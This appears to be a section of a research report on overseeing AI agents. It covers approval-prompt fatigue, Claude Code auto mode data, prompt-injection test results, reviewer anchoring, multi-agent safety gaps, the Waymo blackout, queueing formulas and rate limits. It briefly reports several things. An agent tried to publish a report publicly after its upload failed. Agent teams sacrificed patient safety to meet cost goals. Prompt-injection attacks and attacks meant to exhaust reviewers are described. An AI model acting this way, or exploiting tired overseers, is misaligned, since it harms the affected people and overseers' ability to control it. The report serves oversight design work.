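For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one approval prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. They blocked the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

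| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers had reviewed everything that auto mode allowed, the share of dangerous commands caught would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers blocked 15% of the dangerous commands that auto mode caught but only 5% of those it let through, so the commands it missed were also harder for people to catch. Adding a tired reviewer as a second check therefore helps less than expected from the separate error rates.

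Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change. Some of the decline may reflect differences between testers, since people who click quickly also get through more prompts.

The experiment is good evidence about people clicking through routine prompts, because everyone faced the same kind of test, with a known right answer. It is weaker evidence about engineers at work, because the testers were not on their own projects and had nothing to lose. An engineer protecting their company's database would probably check more carefully. On the other hand, the testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated. The experiment also counted only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode's low rate of needless blocks comes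 from the separate test on employees' work.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking reviewers more questions can make a policy less safe, because reviewers tire. The testers' results help show how. Suppose an agent is about to take one dangerous action during an outage. A rule that asks about only a few actions has a 60% chance of including the dangerous one. If the reviewer is fresh and blocks 17% of dangerous actions, the overall chance of catching it is about 10%. A rule that asks about every action is sure to include it, but if the reviewer has already answered fifty prompts, the chance of catching it is 5%.

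In the earlier example, the outage raised the server agent's questions from ten to sixty. Even without a backlog, that is past the point at which testers were blocking only one dangerous command in twenty. Attackers could exploit the same weakness. The *Singapore Consensus* cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

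### Evidence from real sessions and simulated attacks

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety software had flagged these sessions, and the users had agreed to share their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

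Unlike the testers, these users were working on their own projects. But they chose their own mode, so manual and auto mode users may have differed in skill or in the kind of work they did. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the software flagged 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, the same percentages would mean about six harmful sessions in manual mode and seven in auto mode, making auto mode look slightly worse. Anthropic does not report how often its software flags sessions in each mode, so the comparison is only suggestive.

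OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an equivalent called Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. Trajectory Labs ran each of 72 scenarios ten times.

| Agent | Automated check | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | none (full access) | 19.03% |
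| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | none (bypass mode) | 0.09% |
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | auto mode | 0% |

Auto-review stopped about seven in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Auto mode had almost no attacks to stop because the model had already resisted nearly all of them, so the difference between the products comes mostly from the models. The test excluded the safeguards built into each company's browser tools, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Outside researchers have found other attacks that get past auto mode's classifier.

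In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that an automated check is better than constant prompts but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also doubts that any classifier could stop an attack that uses a software package's ordinary-looking setup instructions to get the agent to fetch a second, malicious package. He prefers to run agents where they cannot reach data or tools that could do harm.

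Anthropic recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems. That advice applies to the server agent, but it assumes the reviewer is more attentive than the average tester.

### What users do to avoid prompts

Approval prompts protect only users who leave them on. In Anthropic's August figures, 25% of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. About half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule pre-approving some commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Around 5% allowed any command. Another 43% allowed programs such as Python to run freely, which is nearly as permissive because an agent can do almost anything with a Python script.

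Each approval prompt makes the sessions that show it a little safer, but the annoyance pushes other users into sessions with no check, and the harm moves there. A company that measured only the prompts it still showed would miss this, because it would see steady approvals while the riskiest commands ran under a rule that somebody wrote months ago to save time.

How much auto mode improves safety therefore depends on what it replaces. Anthropic calls it a substantial improvement for people who had turned the checks off, and "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. While auto mode is on, it suspends users' broadest rules, so the commands they cover also go to the classifier.

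Scaled friction could make bypassing worse, because it adds prompts when people are in the greatest hurry. An engineer who has just answered thirty prompts while trying to restore a service has a strong reason to switch them off, and may forget to switch them back on. At a minimum, the company should record every bypass and have it expire after an hour or so.

### Reviewing plans and watching the work

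Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. A plan is easier to judge because it shows what the agent is trying to achieve, whereas a single command may make sense only to someone who has followed the previous twenty.

The 39% shows that people read plans, but not that they catch dangerous ones. Many users probably reject a plan because they would prefer a different design. Plans also leave out what the agent will do when something goes wrong. In one case at Anthropic, an agent's upload to an internal drive failed, so it tried to publish the report on a public site instead. The plan would presumably have read "upload the report", and a careful reviewer would have approved it. Auto mode blocked the attempt to publish it publicly.

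During an outage, plan review may be most useful for requesting a new plan when conditions change. If the alarm for the failed database canceled approval of the old plan, the engineer would answer one question, whether the agent should stop restarting servers and check the database, instead of sixty about individual restarts. The automated check could handle the separate steps, with a person still approving anything irreversible.

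Users can also supervise an agent by watching it and stepping in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving actions to monitoring them. It argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits".

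The interruptions are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical information or corrections (32%), and 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. In a separate sample of almost a million actions by customers' agents, people appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones.

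Interrupting an agent is also too late once it has taken an irreversible action. Only 0.8% of the actions in that sample appeared irreversible. If a company required approval for just those, a reviewer would see about eight prompts per thousand actions. The figure depends on a model's judgment of each action in isolation, and it would be higher for some agents, but it suggests that requiring approval for irreversible actions is practical even where requiring it for every action is not.

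### Reviewers who adopt the agent's view

A reviewer can read every word of an agent's proposal and still add little if the agent has already shaped their opinion. In October 2026, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) reported a randomised trial with 50 professional analysts. Each analyst used Claude Code to study data and then recommended whether to expand or end a programme. Along the way, they faced four decisions with two defensible options each, such as which statistical method to use. For each decision, a coin toss determined which option the agent would favour. The agent argued honestly for that option, and the analysts did not know about the coin toss.

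The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when 50% would have meant that the agent had no influence. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. The agent's influence on that recommendation is less certain, because the coin toss for the recommendation shifted the result by 17 percentage points, which could be chance.

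Both options in this trial were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake, and the trial measured the agent's influence rather than whether analysts missed a danger. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news article on the trial, reports that the task took only about an hour and concerned a fictional farming cooperative. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 analysts had begun. These limitations are unlikely to fully explain an effect this large, though analysts with their own reputations at stake might have resisted the agent more.

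Many decisions in an outage have no obvious answer. If the server agent proposes a restart and gives good reasons, the engineer will probably agree, but would probably also have agreed to wait if the agent had argued for that. The approval is then weak evidence that restarting is better than waiting. A company can get a more independent opinion by showing the engineer the measurements and asking for a diagnosis before revealing the agent's. This takes longer, so it makes sense only for the few decisions where a mistake would do lasting damage.

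### Agents that review other agents

Agents can also spare people some reviewing by checking each other's work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this with teams in which one agent managed eight others, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the team had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient below $1,000. Meeting both goals was impossible with the data provided, so the result showed which one the agents would sacrifice.

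Teams sacrificed more safety than a single agent did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, a team's detection rate for sepsis was 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most 5 for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't assume that a model with a small gap on one task will have one on another.

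Srinivasan and colleagues tried three kinds of review: each agent had its own reviewer, the agents reviewed one another, or the manager reviewed everyone. Work could not proceed until the reviewer approved it. None of the three reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system.

Diffusion of responsibility seems to have been the main reason for the gap on the sepsis task. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix the problems they found, because those lay outside their part of the work. Statistically, these behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. They explained the gap on the news task less well.

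The teams did best when one agent was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change anyone's work, and when the manager wrote down the safety requirements at the start. Together, these changes brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent on the sepsis task, and close to that level on the news task for every model but one.

The server agent's company could make the same mistake if it gave each server its own agent and reviewer. Each reviewer would see one slow server and a sensible restart, and nobody would be responsible for asking why so many servers were slow. Adding reviewers during an outage would not help. The company would do better to have one agent watch the whole service, with the authority to stop restarts everywhere.

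These results don't contradict the evidence for auto mode, because its classifier has a narrower job. It checks whether the user authorised a particular action and can block it, while the reviewers in the teams were judging pieces of a product that might fail only as a whole. A related problem arises in auto mode when one agent delegates work to another. The first agent's instructions look like a user's to the second agent, so everything seems authorised. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the task at handoff, and check the second agent's actions again when the results come back.

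### Handing control to someone who isn't ready

Automated checks handle the routine decisions and leave people with the hardest ones. After three blocks in a row, auto mode returns control to a user who may have been doing something else for hours. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects this problem to psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Bainbridge observed that the more a machine does, the less its operators practise and the less they know what is going on, so they are least prepared when they have to take over.

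The crash of Air France Flight 447 is a well-known example of a sudden handover going wrong. In June 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic at night, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, with unreliable speed readings and a series of alarms. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and the crew never recognised that the aircraft had stalled. It hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. Other crews had coped with similar sensor failures, so a sudden handover doesn't always end in disaster. But these were trained pilots already at the controls, and an engineer paged at three in the morning starts with much less information.

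Scaled friction can create such a handover by design. If the server agent asks nothing for months and then sends sixty questions in an hour, the engineer has to learn what happened while deciding what to do about it. A better design would involve the engineer at the first minor warning, while there is still time to read. It would also hold irreversible actions until the engineer has caught up, and show the original measurements next to the agent's summary.

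Practice should help too. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without AI to keep the skills they need to judge what an agent produces. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them, much as Anthropic's vendor did with its testers. Ten planted commands would be enough to tell whether an engineer blocks most of them or only one or two, but far too few to distinguish a block rate of 80% from one of 90%. A company should run some of these tests late in a long shift, because a reviewer who does well on the first prompt of the day may do badly on the fiftieth.

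### Fewer prompts or better-supported reviewers?

Anthropic agrees with Mitchell and colleagues that a stream of approval prompts is poor oversight, but they disagree more about the remedy. Anthropic would let a classifier handle routine actions and leave people free to watch and intervene. Mitchell and colleagues argue that using AI systems for long periods itself erodes the attention and skill that oversight needs, so people may lose the ability to intervene even if they are free to do so.

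Mitchell and colleagues would therefore add some friction for reviewers. Before seeing the agent's recommendation on an important decision, reviewers might have to record their own view or say what evidence would change their minds. Employers would provide breaks, rotate people between tasks and stop rewarding them for how much they approve. Mitchell and colleagues also want companies to track warning signs, such as reviews getting faster while the approval rate stays the same, but they admit that this is a form of workplace surveillance.

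Mitchell and colleagues raise one risk, which they have not measured, that applies even to a company that is happy with its reviewers today. Developers often train models on human feedback, which can include approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, training may produce agents that sound more confident, which makes the next round of review harder.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan already under way. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often, which may be an early example of adaptation.

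The evidence for Anthropic's side is stronger on routine actions. Anthropic measured what people do when they see many prompts and found that they caught very little. Mitchell and colleagues draw most of their remedies from other fields and do not test them together on people who supervise agents. But Anthropic's figures cover months, mostly in software, where people can test the results. They can't show what happens to engineers who have let a classifier make the routine decisions for five years. The two approaches are also compatible, since Mitchell and colleagues also propose automated checks and batch review, and a company that saves its engineers hundreds of prompts could use some of the time saved for drills.

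Article 14 of the EU AI Act emphasises capable reviewers more than frequent prompts. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, those people must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and override or reverse it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. The oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, which leaves room for friction that changes with conditions. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

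Article 14 covers only high-risk uses, which include hiring, credit scoring and the safety components of critical infrastructure. It probably wouldn't cover an agent that restarts an online shop's servers, but it could cover one that controls a safety system in a power grid. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so the date for a particular system depends on the current text of the Act.

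## What happens when many agents ask for help at once

A few reviewers can look after hundreds of agents if the agents run into trouble at different times. But agents that share a city, a database or a power supply may all run into trouble within the same few minutes. The best-documented example involves driverless taxis.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Between noon and 11 PM, 829 of Waymo's driverless taxis spent some time in the affected area. Waymo (2026) described what happened to them in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the service.

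Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. Waymo detected the first dark signals around noon, and its cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 PM, requests for confirmation rose well above normal and the answers slowed down. Some cars waited at the junctions, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 PM, Waymo suspended service and stepped up efforts to park the cars or call them back to their depots.

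California's regulator counts a stop if a car stands for two minutes or more and cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo logged 1,593 of these stops in the affected area, which add up to at least 53 hours. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the cars in the rest. Some stops resulted from heavy traffic or other drivers' erratic behaviour rather than dark signals. Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, most crossings would have gone ahead without a long wait.

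The city's account is less favourable. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, told a hearing in March 2026 that problems with the cars began "almost immediately". Her staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Bilal Mahmood, a city supervisor, compared this with the 30 seconds he said the law requires. According to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

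Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed the hotline, which delayed people trying to report roads blocked in the same emergency. The mayor got through by texting Waymo's chief executive. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reports that he texted about a car blocking a fire engine at 5:46 PM, nine minutes before Waymo suspended service, and kept texting over the next three hours.

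This is a clear case of relocated harm. Asking for confirmation may have prevented some collisions at dark junctions, though Waymo's figures don't show how many. The people it delayed included firefighters, ambulance crews and other drivers, who had no say in the rule. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars, told Fortune (2025) that the cars did not appear to have had a software failure, and called the incident an "operational management failure".

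### What Waymo changed

Waymo made two main changes. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that staff can respond sooner. Staff can also mark a region as having a blackout, and cars there ask for confirmation less often. A Waymo product director told the hearing that cars in a marked region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that Waymo also promised to keep a line of communication open during large events.

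The blackout flag reduces friction during an emergency, whereas scaled friction would normally increase it. A reasonable argument supports this. A car that meets one dark signal has to consider whether the light has failed or the car has misread the junction. If it knows that the whole district has lost power, it should expect dark signals, so it has less reason to ask for help. But the flag doesn't make other drivers take turns, and a junction in a blackout may still be more dangerous than usual. Whether the change is safe depends on how often remote workers' answers had prevented mistakes.

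No blackout of similar size appears to have tested the flag by early December 2026, but Waymo's cars had trouble in San Francisco on two other occasions. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that some ran out of charge and blocked traffic over the holiday. On 18 November, several cars caused traffic jams on flooded streets and Waymo paused its service, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026). The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* adds that Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance. Waymo was better prepared than in December, but storms are forecast, unlike substation fires. A flag for blackouts also doesn't help in a flood, so the company needs a response that works even when nobody has predicted the type of emergency.

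### Why the queue grows so quickly

Suppose a company has 800 cars and ten remote workers, who can each answer two requests a minute, or 20 in total. If each car asks for help once an hour, about 13 requests arrive each minute, which uses 67% of the workers' capacity. When the cars get into difficulty independently of one another, more than 20 requests arrive in only about one minute in thirty, and the workers soon catch up.

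Now suppose a blackout makes each car ask once every 20 minutes. Requests rise to 40 a minute, so the queue grows by 20 a minute and reaches 600 after half an hour. A car that asks for help at that point will wait 30 minutes.

That calculation assumes that all 800 cars keep asking at the same rate, but a car waiting for an answer doesn't reach any new junctions. If waiting cars send no further requests, about 310 cars are waiting after half an hour, and the queue eventually levels off at around 400, but only because half the fleet is standing still.

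The blackout is a shared shock, meaning a single event that affects many agents at once. At a larger company with 8,000 cars and a hundred workers, the ordinary ups and downs would be proportionally smaller, but a blackout across the whole service area would still triple the requests.

Scaled friction can create the same problem even when the environment does not. If one alarm raises the threshold for every agent, they all start asking more questions at once. A company that tests the rule on a single agent will see a few extra questions and may conclude that its reviewers can cope. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene as one of the failures that concern AI safety researchers.

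### What the waiting formula shows

Reviewers can fall behind even if they have enough capacity on average. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for enforcing rules on agents while they run, calculates the delay with a standard formula from queueing theory:

average wait = P / (cμ − λ)

Here λ is the number of requests per minute, c is the number of reviewers, and μ is the number of requests each reviewer can answer per minute. P is the probability that a new request has to wait because every reviewer is busy. The Erlang-C formula gives this probability:

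P = B / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)! + B)

where a = λ/μ and B = aᶜ / (c! × (1 − λ/(cμ))). The table applies it to the ten remote workers.

| Requests per minute | Capacity used | Chance of having to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.3 | 67% | 17% | 1.6 seconds |
| 18 | 90% | 67% | 20 seconds |
| 19 | 95% | 83% | 50 seconds |
| 19.8 | 99% | 96% | 4.8 minutes |
| 20 or more | 100% or more | – | grows without limit |

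When requests rise by 10%, from 18 to 19.8 a minute, the average wait becomes about fourteen times as long. A team that seems to be coping well at 90% of capacity therefore has very little room to absorb a surge in requests. Some requests also wait much longer than average. At 19 requests a minute, about one in nine waits more than two minutes.

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that answer times follow an exponential distribution, and that the system has been running long enough to settle. A shared shock violates the first and last assumptions. The formula is useful for deciding how many reviewers to employ on ordinary days, but during a surge the company should compare the number of requests coming in with the number its reviewers can answer.

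The wait also depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a related formula for a single team, in which the wait is proportional to (1 + v)/2, where v is the variance of the handling time divided by the square of its average. For an exponential distribution, v is 1. If one question in thirty takes ten minutes and the rest take ten seconds, the average is still about 30 seconds, but v is almost 13, so the average wait is nearly seven times as long as in the exponential case. A similar correction can account for requests that arrive in bursts, according to the paper.

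Besanson compares the average wait with an action's reversibility window, the time within which somebody can still undo the action without further damage. If the wait is longer than the window, approval comes too late to be useful. Besanson's options include adding reviewers, escalating earlier, and blocking that type of action. Escalating earlier can lengthen the queue, because an agent that asks at the first sign of trouble will probably ask more often.

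### Should agents ask less when reviewers are busy?

In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) study an automated system that sometimes becomes less reliable and shares a fixed team of human reviewers. They prove that the system should send a task to a reviewer only when the expected loss from handling it automatically is at least the reviewer's fee plus the harm from delaying every task behind it.

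That delay can be large. If ten workers together answer 20 requests a minute, each question uses three seconds of the team's time. If 600 more cars join the queue before it clears, one unnecessary question at the front adds half an hour to their combined wait. The threshold formula earlier in this report counted only the delay to the agent that asks, so it overstates the benefit of asking when other agents are queueing.

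As the queue grows, the system should ask about fewer tasks and save its reviewers for the riskiest ones. When the system becomes less reliable, it should ask about more tasks, but only if the added risk of mistakes outweighs the added congestion. That may not hold if the company expects the trouble to last, because it then has a reason to save its reviewers' time for later. In an outage, the queue grows while reliability falls, so the company has to estimate both effects to decide whether the system should ask about more tasks or fewer.

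Wang and Rachev also identify a limit beyond which no threshold works. If, on average over the long run, tasks that need human review arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, either the queue grows forever or unsafe tasks go through without review. A short overload doesn't cross this limit, because the reviewers can catch up afterwards. But some tasks can't wait that long, such as a request for help from a car in the middle of a junction.

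They also simulated a content moderation service where ten tasks arrived each minute and five reviewers could each handle 1.2 tasks a minute. A fixed threshold had an average cost of 58.37, compared with 27.00 for one that responded to the queue and 26.05 for one that also responded to changes in reliability. The first comparison probably overstates the benefit of responding to the queue, because the fixed threshold left the reviewers with an average of 0.22 tasks between them, so they were idle nearly all the time while severe errors went through. If the figures are costs per minute, a rough calculation from the published parameters suggests that a fixed threshold sending 42% of tasks to reviewers would have had a cost of about 23, lower than any of the three. The theory supports responding to the queue, but the simulation is weak evidence of how much a company would gain.

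Wang and Rachev assume that reviewers are always right. *Oversight Has a Capacity* instead simulates a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of requests. Each request beyond that number lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. The simulation used 125 coding-agent actions that a language model and a set of fixed rules had scored for risk. The table shows how many dangerous actions got through.

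| Requests before the reviewer tires | Share of actions to escalate for best safety | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if the agent escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

As the number of escalations grows, safety first rises and then falls. For a reviewer who never tires, the cost-minimising policy on the same actions was to escalate almost everything.

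The paper acknowledges that the shape follows from its assumption that reviewers tire, so the simulation can't confirm that real reviewers behave this way. The best shares of 64% and 72% also wouldn't carry over to ordinary work, because two-thirds of the test actions were labelled as needing approval or a block, whereas most of a real agent's actions are harmless. The best share for a company is probably much lower, and the company would need to measure its own reviewers at several workloads to find it.

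Even a tireless reviewer may do less checking when the queue is long. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, reviewers see signs of how likely each piece of AI work is to contain an error, and decide whether it is worth their time. It is worth checking if the probability of an error is above

θ / (κK)

where θ is the harm from delaying other work, κ measures how quickly the reviewer finds errors, and K is the loss if an error gets through. In one example, risky work becomes more common although the number of tasks stays the same. Reviewers spend longer on it, the queue grows, and θ rises from 0.426 to 1.316. With κ and K both equal to 2, the reviewers' threshold rises from 10.6% to 32.9%. They would previously have checked a piece of work with a 20% chance of containing an error, but they now let it through.

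This is a sensible response to the queue, but it undermines scaled friction. The company makes its agents ask more questions because conditions are risky, and the extra questions lead reviewers to examine each one less. Some of the errors they miss then create more work for the same team. For example, an engineer who hastily approves a bad restart during an outage may have a second failed server to deal with ten minutes later.

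### Shortening the queue, or making it safer to wait

Some remedies reduce the load on reviewers, and others limit the harm while agents wait. The table applies three of the load-reducing remedies to the 800 cars in a blackout.

| Change | Requests per minute | Answers per minute | Capacity used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 20 | 200% |
| 25 workers instead of 10 | 40 | 50 | 80% |
| One question per dark junction every ten minutes, for 100 junctions | 10 | 20 | 50% |
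| 320 cars instead of 800 | 16 | 20 | 80% |

**Spare staff** are the simplest remedy, but on an ordinary day, 25 workers would be busy only 27% of the time. A company can reduce this idle time by sharing reserves between cities, since a blackout in San Francisco doesn't affect Phoenix. Waymo told the hearing that it has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. It declined to give the ratio of remote workers to cars or to say when it would add capacity, so outsiders can't tell how large a surge in requests it could handle. Reserves also have to start within minutes, because half an hour into the example, over 300 cars are already waiting.

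**Grouping identical questions** can save far more work. If forty cars ask about the same dark signal, one worker can answer them all at once. With Waymo's blackout flag, one decision replaces the questions from a whole region.

When many agents share one answer, a mistake in it affects all of them. Their questions may also be less alike than they seem. A traffic signal that has lost power is out for every car, but a pedestrian may be stepping in front of only one of them. A shared answer should therefore cover only the facts the agents have in common, and each agent still has to check the rest for itself.

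**Triage** means answering the most urgent requests first. It can protect the people whom delay would hurt most, though it doesn't shorten the queue. Suppose two of the 40 requests each minute come from cars blocking an emergency vehicle. Even when all ten workers are busy, one becomes free every three seconds on average, so these cars would wait only about three seconds if they went to the front. Waymo has since created a triage system for operational problems, according to SFCTA.

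Somebody has to recognise which requests are urgent, and a car may not know that there is a fire engine three vehicles behind it. Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stalled cars were blocking each other. Such cars have to be freed in the right order, which is difficult if the system treats each one as a separate case. He also suspects, from what he has seen elsewhere in the industry, that handling excess requests poorly can cause longer delays than the shortage of workers alone.

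Safe defaults determine what an agent does until it gets an answer. Besanson proposes denying the action if nobody answers in time. In one example, a purchasing agent needs approval for any order of €50,000 or more, and the order is cancelled if no manager responds within ten minutes. Besanson argues that allowing the action instead would make the approval requirement meaningless whenever reviewers were overloaded. This is convincing for purchases, because the agent can usually place the order later.

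The argument is less convincing for a car at a junction. If the car gets no permission to cross, it stays where it is, which was the harm in San Francisco. Smith says a car that pauses in a lane of traffic to wait for help, as a human driver would not, arguably deserves a lower automation rating than one that keeps moving safely or reaches a safe stopping place. A better default might be to ask before reaching the junction and pull over if no answer comes, or to take a route around the dark area.

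The right default therefore depends on what happens if the agent does nothing. The server agent can leave a slow server running while it waits for permission to restart it, because a slow server still serves some customers. If a disk is about to fill up, the agent needs a temporary measure that its operators have approved in advance, such as saving new orders to a second disk. The default also has to work without a connection to the reviewers. Smith suggests that a power cut could also take down the wireless network, and then neither spare staff nor triage would help.

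**Slowing the agents down** keeps new questions from arriving faster than reviewers can answer them. In the example, the company would have to take 480 of its 800 cars off the road to bring the workers' load down to 80%. Waymo took a drastic version of this step when it suspended service, but by then the queue had been growing for almost an hour. Starting early is better because a car that is already stuck needs an answer before it can leave. The company could have cars finish their current trips but take no new passengers once the average wait for an answer passes 30 seconds.

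Passengers would then have to find another way home, so they would bear part of the harm. The server agent could slow down by starting fewer repairs at once, which would leave some customers without service for longer. Both measures are usually better than letting every agent stop halfway through a task. Wang and Rachev reach a similar conclusion about persistent overload, where the only remedies left are adding reviewers or reducing incoming work.

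## Rate limits, action budgets and release freezes that tighten as a system becomes unstable

Some friction still works when every reviewer is busy, because the company sets a rule in advance and software applies it without anyone having to judge individual actions. But such a rule usually slows good repairs along with bad ones.

### A rate limit that tightens as repairs fail

Engineers often build a rate limit as a token bucket. For the server agent, it could work like this:

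1. The bucket starts full, with five tokens.
2. Each restart uses one token.
3. Every ten minutes, the software adds a token unless the bucket is already full.
4. If the bucket is empty, the agent waits for the next token.

The agent can make five restarts in quick succession, but can average only six an hour in the long run. The most it can make in any period is the size of the bucket plus the tokens added during that period, so it can make up to 5 + 6 = 11 restarts in one hour. A company that wants a strict maximum of six an hour could use a bucket that holds one token and add five tokens an hour.

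To turn this into scaled friction, the company can make the refill rate depend on how many of the agent's recent repairs failed. Suppose 5% normally fail, and the company wants the refill to stop once 30% do. Between those two points, a simple rule is

refill rate = normal rate × (30% − failure rate) / 25%

| Failures in the last 20 repairs | Tokens added per hour | Wait for each token |
|---|---|---|
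| 1 (5%) | 6 | 10 minutes |
| 3 (15%) | 3.6 | 17 minutes |
| 5 (25%) | 1.2 | 50 minutes |
| 6 or more (30%+) | 0 | no new tokens |

In normal conditions, three or more failures in twenty would occur by chance about 7.5% of the time. These false alarms do little harm, because they only affect the agent if it has run out of tokens, and then it waits 17 minutes for a new one instead of ten.

A slower refill doesn't remove the tokens already in the bucket, so the bucket should shrink too. Agents that work on the same service should also share one bucket. If forty servers slow down because their database has failed, and each server has its own agent with five tokens, the agents can make 200 useless restarts at once. If each useless restart loses the equivalent of twenty minutes, the total loss is 4,000 minutes, compared with 100 if the agents share a bucket of five tokens.

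Jarmak (2026) warns in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that unrestricted retries add load when a system's capacity has fallen. Jarmak recommends limiting how much work the system accepts, randomizing wait times so that agents don't all retry together, and reserving some capacity for recovery.

### Budgets that charge more for irreversible actions

A token bucket that deducts one token for every action treats a restart and a deletion alike. An action budget sets the number of tokens separately for each type of action. A sensible way to set that number is to multiply the chance that the action is wrong by the harm if it is.

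| Action | Chance of being wrong | Loss if wrong | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart on a quiet day | 5% | 20 minutes | 1 point |
| Restart during an outage | 50% | 20 minutes | 10 points |
| Delete an old backup | 1% | 5,000 minutes | 50 points |

With 60 points a day, the agent could perform 60 restarts on a quiet day, or delete one backup and perform ten restarts. During an outage, it could perform six restarts. Whatever it chooses, its average loss is at most 60 minutes a day if the point values are accurate. A restart uses more points during an outage only because it is less likely to work.

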